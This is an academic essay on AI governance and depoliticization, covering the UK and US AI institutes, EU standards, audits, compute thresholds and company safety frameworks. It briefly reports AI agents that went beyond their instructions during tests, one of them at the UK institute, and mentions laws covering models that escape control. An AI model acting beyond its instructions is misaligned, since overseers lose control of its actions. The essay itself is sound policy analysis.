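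| The agency needs problems that its tools can treat | Largely holds for current work, but the worry came before the tools | Grant records showing that money follows the size of a risk even where no technical method exists |
| Experts describe the world to fit those tools | Holds in part: they often define the problem narrowly, but it is a real problem | A comparison of the papers and proposals that the field rejects with those it accepts |
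| Politics drops out of the description | Holds for much technical writing, not for the field as a whole | A study of what company executives and ministers read before deciding on a release |
| The project fails | Unproven: some results look good, but outsiders have checked few of them | Independent replication of the main results |
| The project has regular effects anyway | The effects are there, but "anyway" assumes a failure that nobody has shown | A finding that the procedures keep spreading even where they don't reduce harm |
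| The effects extend power | Plausible for companies, but nobody has measured it, and some effects constrain them | A record of what companies do when a safety method costs them sales |
| Nobody needs to have planned it | Fits many researchers and grant holders, but not executives or organised funders | Long fieldwork inside the companies and the foundations that pay for safety research |

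## Handing AI decisions to safety institutes, standards bodies and auditors

Institutional depoliticization needs a planner, unlike Ferguson's anti-politics machine, because someone who holds a power has to give it to another body. Political scientists call whoever gives the power away the principal. For the Bank of England, the principals were Parliament and the Chancellor. One can ask of any AI body who its principal is, what the body can decide, what control the principal keeps, and who takes the blame when something goes wrong.

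### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute can test a model and publish what it finds, but it can't stop a company from releasing the model. Parliamentarians have asked ministers to change this. In July 2025 a minister answered a question about statutory powers by saying that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That October another minister gave peers much the same answer about binding regulatory functions (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Neither promised new powers. In April 2026 a third minister described the institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions, and said it had tested more than 30 models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

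Ministers have therefore delegated little more than research and testing. Companies decide whether to release their models, but ministers didn't give them that power. Ministers and Parliament still decide what the law should be.

The institute is also not at arm's length from government. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announces a body that will work "at arm's length", but that is a different agency, which will run services such as pensions and the Government Car Service. Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* notes that the new minister responsible for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet.

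The renaming of the AI Safety Institute in 2025 shows how much control ministers have over it. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced on 14 February that it would become the AI Security Institute. He said its work "won't change", according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department were addressing. He had added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from anywhere. By contrast, a Chancellor cannot tell the Monetary Policy Committee how to vote, except in an economic emergency.

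The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected that the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory signalled a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. Leaving out bias was also a political choice, and people treated unfairly by biased systems had reason to object. But a named minister made the choice and explained it to an MP whose committee could question him. His department no longer exists, so the committee might now ask who took over the work on bias.

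The institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, which limits it more than any minister does. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had reviewed them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not provide its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls the institute the best-funded government-backed body of its kind, but its funding did not guarantee it access. By 12 October Narayan had announced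 that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports.

Depoliticization theory is about powers that politicians give away, so it explains little about a power British politicians never had. Narayan described the problem better in the same speech. If the British state can't control the technologies the country depends on, he said, "neither can the people that it represents" (quoted in IT Pro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

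### Where ministers might still avoid a decision

A body inside a ministry doesn't necessarily answer to the public. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had given the institute early access to their models, Narayan replied, in another answer headed *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government does not give "a running commentary". In September Byrne (2026), chair of the Commons business committee, complained to de Zoete in a letter headed *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had taken almost two months to answer MPs' request to meet, and had then offered a date when they would be away. He copied the letter to Narayan, whom he evidently regarded as responsible.

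The same day, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, reported to the Commons on AI agents that had gone beyond their instructions during tests that summer. One of the incidents was the institute's own, and it had stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. So the minister still had to answer in Parliament for the institute's mistake. The secrecy and slow replies are faults, but before 2023 Britain had no public body testing these models.

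Ministers could use the institute more subtly, by talking about testing when asked about rules. In an exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, an MP asked how the government would ensure that companies develop AI responsibly, and Narayan named the institute first. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentarian asked whether the institute would draw up red lines for the government's promised AI bill. The minister didn't answer the question, but replied that developers respect the institute and that this is why it gets early access to models.

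Such replies would depoliticize the issue if they made people stop asking for limits, but so far they haven't. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. When Narayan promised in October to look at stronger protections, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told IT Pro that he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

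### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is even easier for politicians to reshape. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, and was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In May 2025 the Trump administration planned to rename it but keep the word "safety", according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Within days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the current name, which omits the word.

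According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and compares American systems with those of adversaries. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". FedScoop thought the centre's primary role was more or less unchanged. That seems right about the testing, but Lutnick gave it a different purpose when he promised that national security would no longer be a pretext for censorship and regulation.

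He could do this with a press statement because no statute established the centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. In June the House science committee voted unanimously to put it into law, with $20 million a year and another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's author, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said this was too little money and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. By late November the bill provided $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). House Republicans hoped to pass the bill before January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)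 reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterms, so the centre will soon have different overseers in Congress.

A statute would make CAISI look more like the Bank of England, since a president could no longer redefine its job so easily. Greater independence from the Commerce Secretary might also make CAISI more accountable, although in the standard account of delegation voters lose some control when a body becomes more independent. The executive now controls the centre, and an Act of Congress would give some of that control to elected legislators, who would have to debate the centre's budget and purpose in public.

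### How a European right becomes a clause

European standard-setting fits the theory better than either institute, because elected legislators there did hand over part of a decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements, many of them in general terms, for high-risk systems such as those that sort job applications or assess people for credit. For instance, a provider must examine its training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and must reduce the remaining risks to an acceptable level, but the Act doesn't say how much bias or risk is acceptable.

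The European Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed standards for meeting the legal requirements. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. A joint technical committee on AI drafts each standard, the national bodies vote on it, and the Commission decides whether to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the reference is published, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must then assume that the provider's system meets the requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use it has to make its own case that it complies with the law.

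The national bodies nominate the experts on the committee. Many of these experts work for companies or consultancies, which can afford to send somebody to years of meetings. Trade unions and consumer groups may take part, some with EU funding, but they can't vote on the final text.

To see what such a committee might have to decide, suppose a system sorts job applications from 1,000 people over 50 and 1,000 younger people. The employer considers applicants qualified only if they have a recent certificate, which 200 of the older applicants and 400 of the younger ones have. The system shortlists 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else.

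| | Over 50 | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hold the certificate | 200 | 400 |
| Shortlisted | 160 | 320 |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 16% | 32% |

If the standard compares qualified applicants, the system treats both groups equally. If it compares all applicants, older people have half the chance of younger ones. Statisticians can calculate both figures, but they can't say which one a right against age discrimination requires, or whether the employer should ask for a recent certificate at all. A committee that can't agree could tell each provider to choose a measure and record its reasons. The legislature would then have passed the choice to the committee, and the committee would have passed it to the provider.

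The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) welcomes the AI Act's aims, but argues that relying heavily on harmonised standards risks moving regulatory power to private actors and limiting democratic oversight. The German research institute also worries that providers of most high-risk systems can assess their own compliance. A company could help write a standard, apply it and then certify its own compliance. The institute wants independent audits of high-risk systems.

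Standardisers can reply that legislators did decide what matters, since they wrote the requirements and chose which uses are high-risk. Parliaments are badly placed to specify how to test a data set, and would be slow to update the specifications. National bodies also put draft standards out for public comment, and the Commission can refuse to publish a standard's reference. The Court of Justice has brought such standards closer to public law. In 2016 it held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, and in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing several product-safety standards that people had previously had to buy.

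This is a good defence of leaving test methods to experts. It works less well for the choice between the two figures in the hiring example, which determines who gets an interview. Public comment doesn't help much either if the people affected don't know that a clause on data quality will settle that choice.

More precise clauses would make compliance easier to check, but they can also make abuse easier to hide. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) develops a formal model of governments that use AI in their own administration and need fixed criteria for reviewing its decisions. In the model, clear criteria expose open violations, but they also let a later government learn what will pass review, so that it can abuse its power while appearing to obey the law. Past a certain point, making the rules more standard and easier to audit can therefore increase the risk of abuse.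 Peterson doesn't discuss the AI Act's standards, but a company that knows which measure of bias an inspector will use could similarly design its system around that measure.

Before the AI Act, a company that made hiring software could choose its own measure of bias, subject to ordinary discrimination law. Even a standard written largely by industry may therefore increase public control, as Britain's fertility authority did. But a more democratic decision is a less hypothetical alternative here than it was for fertility treatment, because legislators were already working on the Act and could have required outside assessment for more systems or settled more of the disputed questions themselves. The Act also lets the Commission write common specifications when suitable standards aren't available. Accountability is thus lower than legislators could have made it, though perhaps higher than before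 the Act. The Weizenbaum Institute's warning is still a prediction, because the duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply.

### The delay in the Digital Omnibus

The first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would have made the starting date depend on when the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were. A standards committee's progress would then have helped determine when the law began to protect people.

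The European Parliament and the member states' governments chose fixed dates instead. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amended law had come into force and that high-risk duties would apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Providers of hiring systems get sixteen more months to prepare, and applicants whom those systems reject on a biased basis must wait that much longer for the Act's protection.

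This brought a technical timetable back into politics, because elected representatives had to vote for the delay and can be criticised for it. But an unelected committee had narrowed their options by not finishing the standards on time. Legislators could either postpone the duties or impose them on companies that had no agreed way to show compliance.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

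The principal is harder to identify with auditors, because a legislature may require the audit but the company being audited often hires the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select.

Accounting has long had a problem with auditors' conflicts of interest. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning even more from consulting for it, and approved accounts that hid huge debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies.

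American legislators are now writing audits into AI law. Illinois brought outside auditors into its frontier AI law with SB 315 in 2026. California's AB 1405, as first drafted, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require companies that train frontier models to write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

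If a company writes its own safety plan and an auditor checks only whether the company followed it, the company has decided how much risk the public should bear. The auditor's signature may make that decision look like a professional finding. If something goes wrong, the company can blame the auditor, and the auditor can say it was not responsible for the plan. A legislature could prevent this by setting a limit on risk in law, though legislators would then have to argue about what the limit should be.

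Even a weak audit usually adds some accountability, because previously no outsider had a right to look. The draft package that the FRONTIER Act comes from could be an exception, because it would also override state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Voters in California can now press their legislature for stricter rules on development, but under the package they would have to persuade Congress, and verification organisations would do much of the checking. Elected politicians would still have chosen this arrangement, so anyone who calls it depoliticization would need to show that Congress was leaving real choices to the verifiers.

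Some developers have also offered to admit outside evaluators without being legally required to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators embedded in it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company could see things they would miss by testing only the finished model, such as a safety team losing an argument about a release date. But the company is the principal in this arrangement, because it invites the evaluators, can presumably ask them to leave, and still decides what to release. Voters and ministers have lost no power. Such a pledge might depoliticize the issue if it persuaded legislators that they needn't act, but that is hard to argue in the case of Anthropic, which has itself drafted a federal bill.

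### When capture is the better explanation

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials may need technical knowledge even to ask a useful question, and the industry is often their source for it.

Some of the most worrying facts about these bodies concern capture. In the letter about voluntary commitments, Onwurah also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic but intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. The press release that DSIT, the science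 department, published in 2025 to announce the British institute's new name included a statement from Amodei. He looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies and to continuing to work with the institute on evaluations. Anthropic was thus a potential supplier to the government, which also tested its models.

This conflict of interest can arise without anyone presenting a political choice as technical, and MPs are arguing about it. It doesn't prove that Anthropic got anything improper. Comparing the institute's findings with those of testers who don't depend on the companies for access could show whether the institute goes easy on companies whose cooperation it needs.

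The two explanations lead to conflicting remedies. If ministers are hiding behind a body, they should take more responsibility for its decisions. If companies have too much influence over ministers, that could make things worse, and the body may need more distance from both. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the danger of capture in arguing for private governance over a central government regulator. It notes that regulated companies can shape rules in their own interest without any corruption. But private bodies can have paying clients, and voters can't remove the people who run them.

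| Body | Is there a real choice with winners and losers? | Has someone recast or relocated it? | Has contest or accountability fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, over which risks to study and whether to regulate | Mostly no: ministers direct the institute and keep the policy decisions | No clear fall, despite secrecy about which models it tests |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, over its purpose and what it tests | Hardly: the Commerce Secretary changed its mission openly | No; a statute might increase accountability |
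| European standards committees | Yes, including how to measure discrimination | Yes, from legislators to committees and sometimes on to companies | Compared with legislators deciding, yes; compared with the time before the Act, probably not |
| Auditors required by law | Yes, if they judge how much risk is acceptable | Partly, depending on whether the law sets the standard they apply | Usually no, unless audits replace stronger public control |
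| Evaluators embedded in companies | Yes, over whether to release a model | No: the company made that decision before and still does | No, unless the pledges persuade legislators not to act |

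## Compute thresholds and capability levels as rules that replace political judgement

Legislators who don't want to leave a decision to a committee can write a numerical threshold into the law. AI laws usually base the threshold on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A company can then work out for itself whether the law applies, and no official has to judge the model.

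The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Digital Omnibus did not change this threshold, which remains in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, updated with amendments up to 27 July 2026.

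### Which side of the line

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a rule of thumb for large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments the model learns from. The 6 is there because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters.

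Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

This is below the threshold. If the company uses the same design but doubles the training tokens to 30 trillion, the total is 1.26 × 10^25, which is above it. The model crosses the threshold at about 23.8 trillion tokens. Versions trained on 23 trillion and 25 trillion tokens would probably behave much alike, but the company would have the extra duties only for the second.

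This calculation includes nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Commission admits that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. But safety tests can't be run until a model exists, and compute has the advantage that it can be estimated earlier. A company has to plan its computing power in advance, so it can know before training begins whether it will exceed the threshold.

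Even so, somebody has to decide what to count. Under the guidelines, a company that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. It doesn't have to count failed experiments, safety tests or the training of a larger "parent" model used to pass abilities on to a smaller one (distillation). The guidelines also allow estimates to be wrong by up to 30%, so a company could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25.

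The compute threshold is a presumption about who has to prove what rather than a fixed rule, and officials exercise judgement on both sides of it. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

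### The choices inside the number

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The model trained on 30 trillion tokens would fall below that threshold and would need about 238 trillion tokens to reach it.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
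| Company size | No minimum | Fullest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California |
| Harms that count | Serious effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Same as California; a fall in share prices is not property damage |
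| Who can change the number | The Commission, by delegated act | The Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The Legislature, after advice from a new state office |

The laws differ most over which harms count. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or escape control. It omits discrimination and unemployment, and it excludes lawful activity by the federal government. None of this can be inferred from the law's compute threshold of 10^26. The EU has a lower threshold and a broader list of harms, but neither threshold follows from the harms its law covers.

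Californian legislators did vote on these choices. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the state senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8. New York then adopted the same definition of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. Copying lets a company follow one rule instead of three, but it also means that one legislature can argue over a figure that the next accepts as an established standard. California's law requires the Department of Technology to align its advice with any federal definition, as far as that suits the law's purposes.

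In New York, there was open lobbying over who would bear the cost. As first enacted, the RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models, according to an analysis published by JD Supra. It also covered some distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing to train. A later amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The definition in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* no longer mentions distillation.

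In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the weaker requirements to a conflict between pressure from technology companies and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. This looks like ordinary politics, with the sponsors conceding some points to a lobby. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the amending bill in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The people who conceded were elected and voters can remove them, even if the result could reasonably be called capture.

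The European threshold has drawn less public attention. It dates from 2023, when negotiators for the Parliament, the governments and the Commission settled the Act's text in closed meetings. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. In February 2026 the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. The public learned of this from an internal note that a news service had seen, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models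 would soon exceed the threshold and that the Commission still hadn't committed to changing it.

The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Of all the choices involved in these numbers, this one best fits rule-based depoliticization. Raising the threshold would free particular companies from certain duties, and officials could present the change as a technical update.

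### What happened to the money supply

Flinders and Buller's examples of rule-based depoliticization include the money-supply targets of Margaret Thatcher's government, which failed. In 1980 ministers published a path for the growth of sterling M3, a measure of money made up mostly of bank deposits. They reasoned that if it grew more slowly, prices would rise more slowly too. They also used the target to tell unions and employers that the government wouldn't print money to rescue them from high wage settlements, so they would have only themselves to blame for lost jobs.

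Sterling M3 and prices soon stopped moving together. Until June 1980 a control known as the "corset" had penalized banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, and banks had avoided it by arranging credit that didn't appear on their own books. When the government scrapped the corset, this lending came back into the figures. Banks also began competing harder for savings and mortgages, so people held larger deposits without spending more. Sterling M3 grew well beyond its target, yet inflation, which the target was meant to reduce, fell from about 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983. Ministers began looking at other measures and making exceptions, and by 1987 they had stopped setting a target for sterling M3.

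Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The 10^25 threshold relies on the regularity that models trained with more computation are usually more capable.

Better algorithms weaken this link even if nobody is trying to avoid the law. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At those rates, a model that needs 10^25 operations today could be matched in a year with between 1.7 × 10^23 and 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That range is too wide for anyone to set a reliable timetable for lowering the threshold.

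Developers can also shift computation from training to use. A reasoning model can work through a problem at length, or try it many times and keep the best answer. The computation this takes when somebody uses the model is called inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. It suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one go might require only 10^24 in a model that uses more inference compute. The first model would be at California's threshold, while the second would be at a tenth of Europe's.

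*Beyond Training* also summarizes work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list other ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model or reusing parts of old ones. They describe what a developer could do, which isn't evidence that any developer has done it to avoid the law. The corset is probably the closer parallel, because the banks did reroute their lending.

One way to improve compute thresholds would be to count both training and inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in either would raise the score by the same amount. But somebody would have to choose the weights, and a company can't know before release how much compute its customers will use on each question. The combined score would be a better guide to capability than training compute alone, though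 it would also be harder for people outside the field to dispute.

### A line that should move both up and down

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, calls hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The British money-supply episode partly supports her. But ministers and their critics in Britain mostly agreed on wanting lower inflation and argued about how to get it, whereas people who want to revise the EU's compute threshold disagree about what it is for.

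A compute threshold meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, because training a dangerous model takes less computation each year. The threshold has to rise if it is meant to catch the leading models, because their developers use more computation each year. The AI Act points towards this second purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", which the Commission interprets as a moving standard. A model that counted as a systemic risk in 2023 could therefore drop out of the category without becoming any safer.

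Raising a compute threshold so that it covers only the newest models may be sensible. Hospitals and software companies adapt to older models, and a regulator with limited staff might do best to watch the newest ones. The operator of an unpatched water system could reply that an old model can still break into it. The two sides disagree about how much risk to accept and who should bear it, but both can present their case as a request to update the threshold.

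Proposals for international agreements show how widely the choice of threshold can vary. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which give figures. Their thresholds for prohibiting a model outright range from 10^24 to 10^27 in training compute, a thousandfold difference. The model trained on 15 trillion tokens would be illegal under the strictest proposal, but under two others it would use too little compute to require even licensing or monitoring. This difference comes from what the proposals' writers fear and what they would give up to prevent it, not from anything that could be measured in the model.

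A compute threshold also differs from a money supply target because it can fail without anyone noticing. When sterling M3 overshot its target, everybody could see it, because the government had published the target and the Bank published the results. If a company trains a dangerous model with 5 × 10^24 operations, no target has been missed and the company has broken no rule. The EU can designate such a model if officials find out about it. California's legislators acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that smaller or less advanced models might one day need further legislation, but for now their law gives officials no similar power.

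### Levels that companies set for themselves

The American laws use compute to decide which companies are covered, then leave the harder judgement to those companies. A large developer in California must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that includes how it defines and assesses capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. New York requires the same, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time a company breaks its own framework and up to $3 million for later violations. Neither law specifies how capable a model has to be before the company must hold it back.

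Several developers adopted such rules voluntarily before legislators took them up. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if tests showed that a model had reached a certain capability level and the company lacked matching safeguards. One such level was the ability to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Rules like this are appealing because people write them before they know which product they will delay.

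Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Managers now have to judge how far ahead they are and what counts as significant, and a rival's progress can change the answer even when the model is no less dangerous.

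Majone's argument about promises explains this rather well. A pledge to pause is easy to keep while no model is near the threshold and hard to keep once one is. Anthropic had kept the power to rewrite its own rule instead of giving it to an outside body, so the pledge would hold only as long as the company was willing to fall behind its competitors. Its defenders can say that a company that stops alone lets a less careful one take the lead, which may be true but was also true when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023.

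OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels. In the April 2025 version, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Two days later it began a restricted release to selected organisations. It reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

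The label evidently had consequences, since OpenAI restricted a product it could have sold more freely. But even at the highest level, the model's release depended on whether the safeguards were sufficient, which OpenAI judged for itself. In August, when OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, it also had to judge how much uncertainty to tolerate. A town council worried about its software could learn that Astra was Critical and still have no say in whether the precautions were good enough.

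OpenAI exercised discretion under a rule, much as the Monetary Policy Committee does under the inflation target. But the Chancellor sets that target in public and Parliament can question the decision, whereas OpenAI wrote the capability levels, assessed its model against them and approved the release.

Like the pledges to admit outside evaluators, these policies took no power from voters, though they might have persuaded legislators that the issue was being dealt with. California's legislators instead made such frameworks compulsory. They noted that the frameworks were already an industry practice among the major developers, but found the resulting reports inconsistent and insufficient.

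### Why a number can be easier to fight over

Without a public rule, an official or manager usually decides each case in private. Opponents can contest a published number more easily. France and Germany could object to the 10^25 threshold because it was in the AI Act, and anyone can calculate which models it would cover. If the Act had merely told the Commission to supervise "powerful" models, the same governments might have pressed for exemptions one company at a time, and outsiders would have found it much harder to see who was benefiting.

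Publishing a figure can also lead to a better one. The Commission proposed a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, consulted the public for a month, and then raised the figure to 10^23 operations. It explained that some of its original examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which the Act wasn't really meant to cover. Anthropic's retreat was news because the company had put its pledge in writing. A journalist can compare two versions of a policy, but can't easily show that managers who never promised anything have become less cautious.

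This defence is convincing about the rules themselves, since voters can know exactly where the thresholds are. It is less convincing about how officials and companies apply the rules, because voters can learn very little about that. In the EU, a provider that disputes its classification has the right to see its file and to be heard before the Commission rejects its arguments. People who think the Commission has wrongly exempted a model have no equivalent procedure, though the Act's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risky model. In California and New York, incident reports and companies' assessments of the risks from their internal use of models are exempt from public records laws. New York's act also gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

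Under SB 53, a company that materially changes the framework it keeps under the law must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This framework need not be the same document as the company's voluntary policy. No official has to approve the change, so a company can lower its own standard as long as it explains why. Legislators can still read the explanation and decide that the company shouldn't be setting the standard. They will also have to revisit their own compute threshold, because the Department of Technology must send them its first advice by 1 January 2027 on whether 10^26 operations still picks out the right models.

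## Claims that AI progress is inevitable and that humanity has one interest

In preference-shaping depoliticization, a politician or an executive keeps all their powers but claims there is no choice to make. The British Labour Party talked about globalization this way in the 1990s. Companies that write their own safety levels, by contrast, do admit that somebody has to choose how much risk to take.

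### Labour and the global economy

Watson and Hay (2003), in *The Discourse of Globalisation and the Logic of No Alternative*, studied the speeches in which Tony Blair and Gordon Brown explained Labour's economic policy, mostly between 1995 and 1997. Blair and Brown presented globalisation as a force that no government controls and that leaves no alternative, only a duty to adapt. Brown said flows of capital were "greater and faster than ever before", and told business leaders in 1996 that "traditional national economic policies" no longer had any relevance. Blair told party supporters who had doubts "to stop living in the past and move with the times".

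Labour gave several reasons why there was no alternative. Sometimes its leaders said markets had become stronger than states, so no government could spend its way out of unemployment. At other times they said companies would take jobs abroad if taxes or labour rules were too burdensome. They also argued that investors expect politicians to let inflation rise, and will trust only a government that limits its own control over policy. Watson and Hay point out that these reasons conflict. If states are powerless, a government can do little to make its companies more competitive, yet Labour promised to do so. Before the 1997 election, its leaders talked about winning investors' trust over inflation. After giving the Bank of England control of interest rates, they said the change was needed to compete in the global economy.

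Watson and Hay think Labour had already decided to court middle-class voters in marginal seats, and that globalization made the new policies look unavoidable. They also cite figures showing that British trade had become more European rather than more global. The share of exports going to other EU countries rose from around 40% in 1960 to about 60% four decades later.

But we can't learn Labour leaders' motives from their speeches, or test a claim about capital with export figures. The risk of capital leaving did partly constrain governments. When President François Mitterrand increased spending to end France's recession in 1981, capital left the country, and the government devalued the franc three times within two years before turning to austerity. Still, Denmark and Sweden had open economies and kept taxes much higher than Britain's, which suggests that governments had more choice than Labour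 admitted.

A claim of this kind can also become true because people act on it. Investors act on what they expect a government to do. If every major party says that high taxes drive companies away, a company has good reason to threaten to leave. Watson and Hay argue that people then took Labour's own reforms as further evidence of the constraints it had described.

### Thirty-one texts about AI

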